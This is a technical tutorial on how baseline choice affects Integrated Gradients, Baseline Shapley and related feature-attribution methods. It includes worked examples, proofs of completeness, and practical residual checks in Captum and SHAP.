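# Baseline dependence and sum stability in feature attribution

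## What a baseline is and why attributions need one

Feature attribution techniques explain single outputs of machine-learning models. A model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the features, and returns one number f(x), such as an estimated rent, a medical risk, or a score for the label "dog". An attribution is the number a method assigns to one feature for its share in that output. A lender can use attributions to see which entries on an application counted most towards a refusal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used them to identify which parts of a retinal photograph mattered when a neural network graded diabetic eye disease.

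Many attribution methods divide the difference f(x) − f(b) among the features, where f(x) is the model's output at the input x and b is a second input called the baseline. The total is the sum of the attributions for one prediction, and the split is how that sum is divided among the features. Changing the baseline can change both, even when the model and the input stay the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues note that when people blame a cause for an outcome, they implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. Most models offer no direct way to make this comparison because they need a number for every feature. Somebody therefore has to choose a second input, the baseline, whose numbers stand for absence.

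### The linear model

Suppose a model estimates monthly rent in euros as 20 times the floor area in square metres minus 30 times the distance to the city centre in kilometres. For a 50-square-metre flat 4 kilometres from the centre, it estimates 1,000 − 120 = 880. The obvious attributions are 1,000 for area and −120 for distance. More generally, a linear model y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ with fixed weights wᵢ hardly seems to need an attribution method, since feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ.

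That answer contains an assumption, which Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, make explicit: it compares each xᵢ with zero. For the flat, this means a comparison with a dwelling of no floor area in the exact centre of the city. A tenant who wants to know why the flat costs more than her present one, which has 40 square metres and lies 6 kilometres out, needs other numbers. The model puts her present rent at 620. The difference of 260 consists of 20 × (50 − 40) = 200 for area and −30 × (4 − 6) = 60 for distance. Distance counted for −120 against zero and counts for +60 against her present flat. The general formula is

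wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ),

and wᵢxᵢ is the special case bᵢ = 0. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the same formula as the natural way to account for a change in a linear function when its variables move from one set of values to another.

The meaning of a zero in the data often depends on an arbitrary coding choice. Chen and colleagues consider a linear model with height, weight and gender as features, and explain its output for a man. With an all-zero baseline, gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1. The two versions of the model return the same output for every person, but a gender value of 0 means a man under the first coding and a woman under the second. Recoding the baseline together with the input removes the discrepancy. If the baseline is a woman, for example, the attribution is −10 under either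 coding.

Zero can also be an extreme value for a feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a hypothetical medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature, and a patient whose reading is zero, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, the reading gets no attribution because xᵢ − bᵢ = 0.

### Completeness, and the proof that it needs a baseline

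In the rent example the attributions add up to the difference between the two estimates. This property is completeness. For attributions a₁, …, aₙ it requires

a₁ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(b).

The idea of completeness comes from economics, where each party's share of a joint cost has to add up with the others to the total. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls it efficiency. Completeness puts attributions in the same units as the output, which matters most when people use the output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and not only to pick the top label.

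A more ambitious requirement would drop the baseline b and have the attributions add up to f(x). Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that no method can meet this requirement and also satisfy what they call sensitivity. Sensitivity requires that a feature which never affects the output gets an attribution of zero, and few people would want to give it up. The proof needs only a constant model. Let f(x) = c for every x, with c ≠ 0. No feature affects the output, so every attribution is zero, and the attributions cannot add up to c. With a baseline the contradiction disappears, because the attributions only have to add up to f(x) − f(b) = c − c = 0.

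The argument is valid, but it shows only that some quantity must be subtracted from f(x) before the rest is divided among the features, and that this quantity must equal c for a constant model. Both the output at a single reference input and an average of outputs over many inputs meet this requirement. One can also reject a premise. Taimeskhanov and Garreau themselves consider completeness and sensitivity too restrictive, and they build a framework that drops both.

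Another apparent way out is to let the attributions add up to f(x) with the help of an extra term that belongs to no feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write explanations in this form, as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ. For a constant model φ₀ has to be c, so the term is the baseline's output on the other side of the equation. Their own formula for linear models, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), uses the average value E[xᵢ] of each feature as its baseline. The offset φ₀ must then be the model's output at the average input. (The paper prints only the intercept of the model there, and with that value the sum generally misses f(x).)

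*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that every additive method requires a reference point, implicitly or explicitly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the common advice to choose a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the attributions sum to approximately f(x) and a reader can treat them as a division of the output itself. This makes the reference point easy to overlook, even though the small baseline output is still subtracted from f(x).

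Completeness also largely determines how attributions are split among features in simple models. If the output depends only on feature j, every other feature gets zero, so feature j must get all of f(x) − f(b). Linearity is the property that attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each. A linear model is a sum of one-feature models, so a method with all three properties must assign wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) to feature i. The attributions are also uniquely determined for any other sum of one-feature functions, including nonlinear ones. Once the baseline is fixed, such methods can disagree only about models in which features interact.

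### Integrated Gradients

A non-linear model has no fixed weight for each feature. The closest substitute is the gradient, whose entries ∂f/∂xᵢ give the rate at which the output changes when feature i alone changes slightly. This rate is always wᵢ in a linear model, but it varies with the input in a neural network, which is a function composed of many layers of simple operations. We therefore have to specify the input at which we measure it.

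Attributions that use only the gradient at x can add up to far more than the change in output. Sun and Sundararajan describe a firm that buys a good abroad, with spending equal to quantity times price times exchange rate. Quantity rises from 4 to 5, price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values attributes 18 to quantity, 82.5 to price and 30 to the exchange rate, for a total of 130.5.

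The gradient can also give a feature far too little credit because of saturation, where increasing the feature further no longer changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Real networks saturate too. When Sturmfels and colleagues moved gradually from a baseline image to a photograph, an image classifier's output for the correct label rose early and then levelled off.

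Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, takes the gradient all along the straight line from b to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

The point b + α(x − b) lies a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance feature i covers. For the saturating function, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the rest, so the average is ½. The distance is 2, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, as it should be. For the importing firm, the formula gives about 8.6 for quantity, 62.3 for price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

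Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = f(b + α(x − b)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ at that point. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(b), equals the sum of the IGᵢ. The theorem requires f to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues say that networks built from the usual components satisfy both conditions.

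In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over m points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise users to compare the computed total with f(x) − f(b) and to raise m if the two differ noticeably.

By the same proof, any smooth path from b to x gives attributions with the same total, though usually split differently among the features. The argument for the straight line is symmetry. Suppose two features play interchangeable roles in the model and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives such features equal attributions.

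### Baseline Shapley

Baseline Shapley needs no gradients, so it also works for models whose output changes in jumps, such as decision trees. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Chen and colleagues explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. How much an employee adds depends on who is already there, so the employee's Shapley value is the average rise in profit when that employee arrives, taken over every order in which the employees could arrive.

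Sundararajan and Najmi put features in the place of employees. All features start at their baseline values and switch to their values in x one at a time. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in S have their values from x and the rest have their values from b. Then

BSᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders of the n features and P is the set of features that come before i in the order. The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i, the jump in the output when it switches.

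Completeness can be proved here without calculus. Switching the features one at a time, in any order, changes the input from b to x. When the resulting changes in output are added, each intermediate output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave f(x) − f(b). Every order gives this total, so the average over orders does too.

There are usually too many orders to use them all. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) gives a figure of about 3.2 × 10¹⁹³⁰ for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. One remedy is to sample orders at random. Because the cancellation happens within each order, even a single sampled order gives the exact total, but the split depends on which orders are sampled.

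Sundararajan and colleagues also object that, partway through an order, the model receives a mixture of pixels from the photograph and the baseline, which may be unlike anything in its training data. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients passes only through darker versions of the same photograph. The objection matters for images, but less for a table of largely unrelated quantities, where a mixed row can be ordinary.

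DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP, two faster methods for neural networks, belong to the same group. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which runs both x and b through the network, compares each internal unit's value in the two runs, and passes the difference in output back to the features layer by layer. Deep SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, keeps this backward pass but computes the shares inside each small component as Shapley values. Both methods depend on the network's structure, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions.

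### One product, two methods

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with the input x = (2, 3) and the baseline b = (0, 0). The outputs are 6 and 0, so the attributions must sum to 6.

For Integrated Gradients, the line from b to x consists of the points (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α on the line and averages 3/2. Multiplying this average by the distance 2 gives 3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which equals 2α and averages 1, and multiplying by the distance 3 also gives 3. Replacing the integral with a sum over m points gives 3(m + 1)/m for each feature, so the total is 6.3 with 20 points and 6.02 with 300.

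Baseline Shapley averages over the two orders in which the features can switch. If x₁ switches first, the output stays at 0, since 2 × 0 = 0, and then rises to 6 when x₂ switches, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 6. If x₂ switches first, x₁ gets 6 and x₂ gets 0. The average is 3 for each feature.

Both methods therefore return (3, 3). Multiplying the distances by the gradient at x alone would have given (6, 6), for a total of 12.

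The two methods agree on the importing firm's spending because it is a product in which no feature occurs twice. Sun and Sundararajan, who use the economists' names for the methods, prove that they agree exactly when the function is a sum of such products and one-feature functions. For other functions the splits differ, as two examples from Sundararajan and his co-authors show. The baseline is (0, 0) throughout.

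| Model | Input | Total | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (2, 3) | 6 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1 | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | 216 | (180, 36) | (170, 46) |

The minimum of x₁ and x₂ shows why. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller, so the output depends only on x₁, and x₂ gets no credit. When the features switch one at a time, the output stays at 0 until both have switched, so the last one to switch gets all the credit. Each feature is last in half of the orders, so averaging over the orders splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

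There are other candidates besides these two. Schut and colleagues define a family of methods with an adjustable step size, the number of features that move from b to x together. The method is Baseline Shapley when the step is one feature and Integrated Gradients when it is all n features. They prove that every step size satisfies the same eight axioms, including completeness, linearity and symmetry, so those axioms don't determine a unique split.

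## How the total and its division among features move with the baseline

Baseline dependence is any change in the attributions when only the baseline changes. The change in the total depends only on the model's outputs at the two baselines, but the division among features can change greatly even when the total stays the same.

### The change in the total

Take any complete method and two baselines, b and c. With b the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), and with c they add up to f(x) − f(c). Subtracting one from the other cancels f(x):

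total with c − total with b = f(b) − f(c).

When a user swaps baseline b for c, the total changes by the difference between the model's outputs at the two baselines. This difference doesn't depend on the input or the attribution method, so the totals for Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley and DeepLIFT all change by the same amount for every input. A user can calculate the change in advance by running the model on b and c, without computing any attributions.

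In the rent model, the output is 0 for a dwelling in the exact centre with no floor area and 620 for the tenant's present flat. Replacing the first baseline with the second lowers the total by 620 for every flat in the city, so the total for the 50-square-metre flat falls from 880 to 260. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, explained one temperature prediction of a climate network against four baselines and obtained totals of 15.4, 1.3, −0.3 and −2.6 °C. The network's outputs at those baselines were about 0, 14.1, 15.7 and 18 °C. These differences account for all of the variation in the totals, so a large change in the total is not evidence against a method.

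Subtracting the totals for two inputs x and y with the same baseline likewise gives f(x) − f(y), whatever the baseline is. The difference between two flats' totals therefore always equals the difference between their estimated rents, even though each total depends on the baseline.

If f(b) = f(c), the identity gives a change of zero, so a complete method must give the same total with either baseline. Such baselines are equal-output baselines. There are many of them, because when the output varies smoothly with n features, the inputs that share one output usually form a surface of n − 1 dimensions, which for two features is a curve.

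Baselines with the same output can look very different. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a black image and an image of pure noise both contain no objects, so a classifier may give each a score near zero for "elephant". They add that a photograph of a microscope could also score zero after a very slight, carefully designed alteration, but warn that using it as the baseline can leave artefacts of the altered photograph in the attributions. These artefacts would not be visible in the total, because all three baselines lead to nearly the same sum.

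### One product, four baselines

With f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients returned (3, 3). Now let the baseline be (1, 0), where the output is still 0. The line to the input consists of the points (1 + α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is x₂ and the gradient for x₂ is x₁, so

IG₁ = (2 − 1) · ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 1 · 3/2 = 1.5,

IG₂ = (3 − 0) · ∫₀¹ (1 + α) dα = 3 · 3/2 = 4.5.

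From (0, 1), another baseline with output 0, the line consists of the points (2α, 1 + 2α), and

IG₁ = (2 − 0) · ∫₀¹ (1 + 2α) dα = 2 · 2 = 4,

IG₂ = (3 − 1) · ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 2 · 1 = 2.

At (1, 1) the output is 1. The line consists of the points (1 + α, 1 + 2α), and

IG₁ = (2 − 1) · ∫₀¹ (1 + 2α) dα = 1 · 2 = 2,

IG₂ = (3 − 1) · ∫₀¹ (1 + α) dα = 2 · 3/2 = 3.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Total | Integrated Gradients |
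|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | (3, 3) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 6 | (1.5, 4.5) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 6 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | (2, 3) |

The first three rows have the same total but lead to three different conclusions about which feature counted for more. With the baseline (0, 0), the two features get equal attributions. With (1, 0), x₂ gets three times as much as x₁, and with (0, 1), x₁ gets twice as much as x₂. Changing any of these baselines to (1, 1) lowers the total by 1, as the identity implies.

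Sun and Sundararajan give the attributions for this product with any baseline:

a₁ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ + b₂)/2 and a₂ = (x₂ − b₂)(x₁ + b₁)/2.

For the input (2, 3) and a baseline (t, 0), the formula gives 3 − 1.5t for x₁ and 3 + 1.5t for x₂, which add up to 6 for every t. The split is (0, 6) at t = 2 and (−12, 18) at t = 10. A fixed total therefore does not limit the size of the individual attributions. Even when the total is zero, they need not be small. For example, the baseline (6, 1) has the same output as the input, but the attributions are −8 and 8.

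Baseline Shapley returns the same numbers, because the function is a product in which no feature occurs twice. With the baseline (1, 0) again, if x₁ switches first, the output stays at 0 and then rises to 6 when x₂ switches. If x₂ switches first, the output rises to 3, and x₁ then adds another 3. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives 1.5 for x₁ and 4.5 for x₂.

### A function on which the methods differ

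The two methods give different attributions for the function min(x₁, x₂). Below, the input is (1, 3) and the function equals 0 at every baseline, so the total is always 1.

| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (½, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| (2, 0) | (−½, 1½) | (−½, 1½) |

Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 2) leaves the Integrated Gradients attributions unchanged, but under Baseline Shapley it moves half of the total from x₂ to x₁. The two methods then agree, because x₁ is now the smaller feature at every point where either method evaluates the function. The function equals x₁ at those points, so x₂ receives no credit.

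Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (½, 0) reverses the comparison. The move shifts 0.6 of the total from x₁ to x₂ under Integrated Gradients, but only 0.25 under Baseline Shapley. On the line from (½, 0) to (1, 3), x₂ is the smaller feature until both reach 0.6, so it receives 0.6 and x₁ receives the remaining 0.4.

At the baseline (2, 0) the methods agree again, and x₁ has a negative attribution because it falls from 2 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Which method is steadier on this function depends on where the baseline moves. Comparing two methods at one baseline also gives little information about how they compare at another.

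### Baseline dependence without interactions

In the product and the minimum, the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Attributions can depend on the baseline even without such an interaction. Let f = x₁ + x₂ and x = (3, 1). The baselines (0, 2) and (2, 0) both have an output of 2, so the total is 4 − 2 = 2 with either. Each feature gets xᵢ − bᵢ, which gives (3, −1) from (0, 2) and (1, 1) from (2, 0). The attribution of x₂ changes sign although the total, the model and the input are the same.

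These signs are easy to interpret in the rent model. A flat of 31 square metres in the exact centre has the same estimated rent as the tenant's present flat, 620. Measured from her present flat, the new flat's attributions were 200 for area and 60 for distance. Measured from the central flat, they are 20 × (50 − 31) = 380 for area and −30 × (4 − 0) = −120 for distance, which also add up to 260. The distance attribution is positive in the first comparison because the new flat is closer to the centre than her present one, and negative in the second because it is farther out than the central one.

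*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of baseline among several things that can distort the size or direction of attributions for models that predict continuous quantities. The word "distort" suggests that a poor baseline hides a correct value, but the rent example has no such value. Sarpong and Commey regard baseline dependence as correct behaviour, and call it a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present an attribution as canonical when it depends on the baseline.

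Their rule works for the tenant, who knows which flat she wants to compare with. It helps less when a user has two baselines with the same output and no reason to prefer either. Both sets of attributions are correct for their own baselines, but the user still does not know which comparison to make.

### Comparisons that do not depend on the baseline

Some comparisons between inputs survive a change of baseline. Suppose the model is additive, which means that it is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ). Each feature then gets

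aᵢ(x) = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ),

the only split that completeness, linearity and sensitivity allow. For two inputs x and y and the same feature i,

aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(y) = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(yᵢ).

Replacing the baseline b with c adds the constant gᵢ(bᵢ) − gᵢ(cᵢ) to feature i's attribution for every input, so the difference between two inputs' attributions for that feature does not depend on the baseline. On a graph of feature i's attribution against its value, the whole curve moves up or down without changing shape.

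For two flats of 40 and 60 square metres, a baseline area of zero gives area attributions of 800 and 1,200, while a baseline of 50 square metres gives −200 and 200. The difference between the flats is 400 in both cases, but the average absolute attribution falls from 1,000 to 200. In an additive model, a ranking of features by average absolute attribution therefore depends on the baseline, while a ranking by how much their attributions vary from input to input does not. Comparisons between two features of the same input also depend on the baseline, because changing it shifts each feature's attributions by its own constant.

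Interactions break the result. In the product x₁x₂, compare the inputs (2, 3) and (2, 1), which have the same value of x₁. In an additive model x₁ would get the same attribution in both. Here the two attributions differ by

(2 − b₁)(3 + b₂)/2 − (2 − b₁)(1 + b₂)/2 = 2 − b₁.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions of x₁ are 3 for the first input and 1 for the second. With (1, 0), they are 1.5 and 0.5. With (3, 0), they are −1.5 and −0.5, so the second input now has the higher attribution. The model's output is 0 at all three baselines. Only the comparison of totals between inputs is independent of the baseline in every model.

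The same distinction matters when converting attributions measured from zero into attributions measured from another input r. Subtracting the attributions for r from those for x gives the exact result in an additive model but fails in general. Sun and Sundararajan explain that the subtraction accounts for a change from r to zero followed by a change from zero to x, so it ignores how the function behaves between r and x.

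For the product x₁x₂, subtracting attributions measured from zero can divide the change between the features incorrectly. Let x = (2, 3) and r = (2, 0). Measured from zero, the attributions are (3, 3) for x and (0, 0) for r, so subtraction gives (3, 3). But x₁ equals 2 in both inputs, so it cannot have caused any of the change. Calculating the attributions for x directly from r gives (0, 6).

### The blind spot at the baseline value

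x₁ gets zero in that calculation because both methods give zero to any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline, however much the model relies on it. Integrated Gradients multiplies the feature's average gradient by xᵢ − bᵢ, which is zero. In Baseline Shapley, switching the feature from its baseline value to its input value changes nothing, so every marginal contribution is zero. In the product, x₁ gets 0 when the baseline is (2, 0), even though tripling x₁ would triple the output.

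*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a blood-sugar reading of zero. The reading may be the main reason for the model's high risk estimate, but it receives zero attribution under an all-zero baseline because it equals its baseline value.

Images have the same problem. With a black baseline, black pixels get no attribution even when they make up the object. The article's Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a killer whale does not highlight the black parts of the animal. If the baseline is another colour, pixels of that colour get no attribution instead.

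The article adds that the inventors of Integrated Gradients knew about this effect, and that it follows from the purpose of a baseline. If the baseline value stands for absence, a feature at that value should get no credit. This is a problem when the model also uses that value as evidence.

With Integrated Gradients, a feature's attribution usually shrinks gradually to zero as its value approaches the baseline. The attribution's size cannot exceed the distance |xᵢ − bᵢ| times the steepest gradient for that feature on the line from the baseline to the input, so almost-black pixels tend to get little attribution from a black baseline. Baseline Shapley on a decision tree can give a large attribution even to a small difference from the baseline. For example, this can happen if the tree splits on blood sugar just above the baseline value and the reading is just above the split.

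A user can also deliberately give a feature zero attribution by setting its baseline value to its actual value. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant who was refused a loan by a model and wants to know about things she can change, such as getting a high-school diploma, and not about her age. If the baseline has her age, age gets no attribution, and the total is the difference between the model's output for her and its output for a baseline applicant of the same age. Age still influences the other attributions, because every input that the method evaluates includes her age. If the model gives a diploma more weight for young applicants, the diploma's attribution will reflect that.

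We can also use the blind spot to prove that additive models are the only ones in which the earlier comparison between inputs always works. Suppose that, for all inputs x and y and every feature i, aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(y) is the same for every baseline.

1. Take y itself as the baseline. All attributions for y are then zero, so the difference equals the attribution of feature i for x measured from y.
2. Take zero as the baseline, and write hᵢ(x) for the attribution of feature i for x. The difference is now hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y), and by assumption it equals the attribution in step 1.
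3. If x and y have the same value of feature i, the blind spot makes that attribution zero, so hᵢ(x) = hᵢ(y). Hence hᵢ depends on the value of feature i alone.
4. By completeness, f(x) is f(0) plus the sum of the hᵢ, which is a sum of one-feature functions.

The argument uses only completeness and the blind spot, so it covers both Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley.

### Dependence on the baseline and dependence on the path

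Even with a fixed baseline, the split can change with the path taken to the input. For the product x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), raising x₁ first gives attributions of (0, 6), raising x₂ first gives (6, 0), and the straight line gives (3, 3).

For two features, Sun and Sundararajan use Stokes' theorem to express the size of this effect geometrically. The theorem relates an integral around a closed curve to an integral over the region inside it. Two paths with the same endpoints form such a curve if they do not cross. The difference between a feature's attributions along the two paths is, up to sign, the integral of ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the region between them. This mixed derivative measures the interaction between the features, or how quickly the gradient for one changes as the other changes.

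For the product, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the difference between two paths' attributions equals the area they enclose. The straight line and the path that raises x₁ first enclose a right triangle with legs of 2 and 3. Its area is 3, which matches the gap between the attributions of 6 and 3 for x₂. In an additive model the mixed derivative is zero, so all paths give the same split, but the attributions still depend on the baseline.

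Moving the baseline usually brings in both effects, because a new starting point requires a new path. One can separate them by comparing the straight line from c to x with a detour that goes from c to b and then from b to x. Write IG(x; b) for the attributions of x with the baseline b. The detour gives IG(b; c) + IG(x; b), so

IG(x; c) − IG(x; b) = IG(b; c) + path term,

where the path term is the difference between the straight line and the detour. IG(b; c) adds up to f(b) − f(c), the whole change in the total. The path term adds up to zero and only moves credit between features.

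In the product example, moving the baseline from b = (0, 0) to c = (1, 1) changes the attributions from (3, 3) to (2, 3). This change of (−1, 0) is the sum of IG(b; c), which is (−½, −½), and the path term, which is (−½, ½). Each component of the path term has absolute value ½, the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 3). For f = x₁ + x₂, the path term is zero, so when the baseline moves from (0, 2) to (2, 0), the change in the attributions, (−2, 2), equals IG(b; c).

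The blind spot also depends on the path. From (2, 0), a path could lower x₁ to 0, raise x₂ to 3 and then bring x₁ back to 2. This path would give attributions of (6, 0), whereas the straight line gives (0, 6). The path methods that Sundararajan and colleagues define exclude such detours, because each feature may move only towards its input value.

Mathematical arguments can narrow the choice of path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and give new sets of axioms that do single it out. One set consists of linearity, completeness, sensitivity and what they call symmetric monotonicity. These results give anyone who accepts the axioms a reason to use the straight line from the baseline to the input,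 but they don't determine which baseline to use.

The path's effect varies in practice. Schut and colleagues use an adjustable step size, which changes the path but not the baseline. On two image datasets, they found that even large step sizes gave maps very similar to a sampled estimate of Baseline Shapley.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three methods, each with a different path, on 500 images using an all-zero baseline, an average-colour baseline and a blurred copy of the input. It measures performance with DiffID, a benchmark score where higher is better. The difference in score between the best and worst baselines was 0.147 for Integrated Gradients, 0.078 for Guided Integrated Gradients, which adapts its path to the model's gradients, and 0.032 for the paper's own spectral path.

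These ranges describe scores, not attributions, and two quite different attribution maps can have the same score. The individual results still show that the effect of the path depends on the baseline. With the all-zero image as the baseline, the spectral path scored 0.345 and the straight line 0.156. With the blurred copy, they scored 0.314 and 0.304.

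## How to test the stability of the sum

"Sum stability" here means how little the total attribution varies when the baseline changes and the model, input, method and settings stay the same. It is not an established term in research on feature attribution. One can measure it by the range or standard deviation of the totals over a set of baselines. For the product x₁x₂ and the input (2, 3), the exact totals from the baselines (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 6, 6, 6 and 5, which gives a range of 1.

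Sum stability is easy to confuse with two other quantities, and a useful test measures all three:

1. The completeness residual is the gap between the computed total and f(x) − f(b) at one fixed baseline.
2. The variation of the total across baselines is sum stability itself. For a complete method it should match the variation of f(b).
3. The variation of the split among equal-output baselines is baseline dependence that leaves the total unchanged.

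### The residual at one baseline

*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (Lelièvre and Chen, 2024) gives a common version of the sum that approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients. It averages the gradients at the fractions 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 of the way from the baseline to the input. This is a right-endpoint sum because it uses the gradient at the far end of each of m equal steps.

For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 3), point number t on the line is (2t/m, 3t/m). The gradient for x₁ there is 3t/m. The average of t/m over all m points is (m + 1)/(2m), so x₁ gets

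2 · 3(m + 1)/(2m) = 3(m + 1)/m.

The same calculation gives x₂ an equal amount, so the total is 6(m + 1)/m. The correct total is 6, so the residual is 6/m, or 0.6 at m = 10 and 0.06 at m = 100.

The residual also depends on where in each step we measure the gradient. If we measure it at the midpoint, the total for this product is exactly 6 even with a single point, because the gradient changes at a constant rate along the line.

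Networks are harder to integrate because many of their components have kinks, where the gradient jumps. For example, the function max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)) stays at 0 for the first third of the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (5, 2), then rises linearly to 2. A right-endpoint sum has a residual of 0.10 with 10 points, 0.18 with 11 and 0.01 with 100. Because adding a single point can increase the residual, it is better to multiply the number of points, m, by a large factor than to raise it slightly.

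*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing the residual with the size of the output as a heuristic for whether it is large. Comparing it with f(x) − f(b) can fail when the two outputs are close. For example, from the baseline (6, 1), the product's exact total is 0, but the attributions are −8 and 8. With 100 points, the residual is −0.08, which is 1.3% of the output and 0.5% of the sum of the absolute attributions, but its percentage of the total is undefined. The sum of the absolute attributions is a safer comparison because it is zero only when every attribution is zero.

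For some methods, the residual is almost always zero and therefore uninformative. Baseline Shapley gives the exact total even with one sampled order. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by a regression on random subsets of features, can constrain the regression to give the correct total. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) found a residual of at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 3,240 KernelSHAP explanations, and notes that the method guarantees this by construction, so it carries no information about stability.

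### The checks in Captum and SHAP

Captum, a library for PyTorch neural networks, returns the residual along with the attributions if the user sets `return_convergence_delta` to true. Captum's reference page, *Integrated Gradients*, calls the residual the "convergence delta", and there is one value per input. By default, Captum uses 50 points and Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses the points' positions and weights to integrate polynomials very accurately. Users can choose right-endpoint sums instead. If the user doesn't supply a baseline, Captum uses zero for every feature. The page doesn't specify a tolerance, so users must decide which residuals to accept.

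Captum's tutorial includes the function with the kink a third of the way along the line. With 100 points, the attributions are 3.3428 and −1.3371. The exact values are 3⅓ and −1⅓, so the residual is 0.0057, about 0.3% of the output. Another example in the tutorial has its kink exactly halfway along the line, where a symmetric rule puts half of its weight on each side. The residual for that example is only 0.000012.

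SHAP, a library that implements the methods of Lundberg and Lee, has a setting called `check_additivity` for models built from decision trees. The setting is on by default and checks that the attributions for each row of data, plus an expected value, equal the model's output. The expected value is the average output over the reference distribution, so it takes the place of f(b). The check runs only when the user explains the model's margin, which is the raw score before any conversion to a probability.

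SHAP's documentation gives no numerical tolerance for this check. One of the library's tests, which the software-security company Snyk reproduces, requires the largest gap to be below 10⁻⁶ for a small ensemble of regression trees. That limit is reasonable for an exact algorithm. Captum's gap for the function with the kink is several thousand times the limit, although its attributions are accurate enough for most purposes.

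SHAP's documentation warns that the attributions and predictions must refer to the same rows in the same order and use the same output scale. A user who repeats SHAP's comparison by hand without meeting both conditions can find a gap even though nothing is wrong. For example, if the attributions and the expected value add up to a log-odds score of 2, the matching probability is 0.88, so comparing the sum with the predicted probability would show a gap of 1.12.

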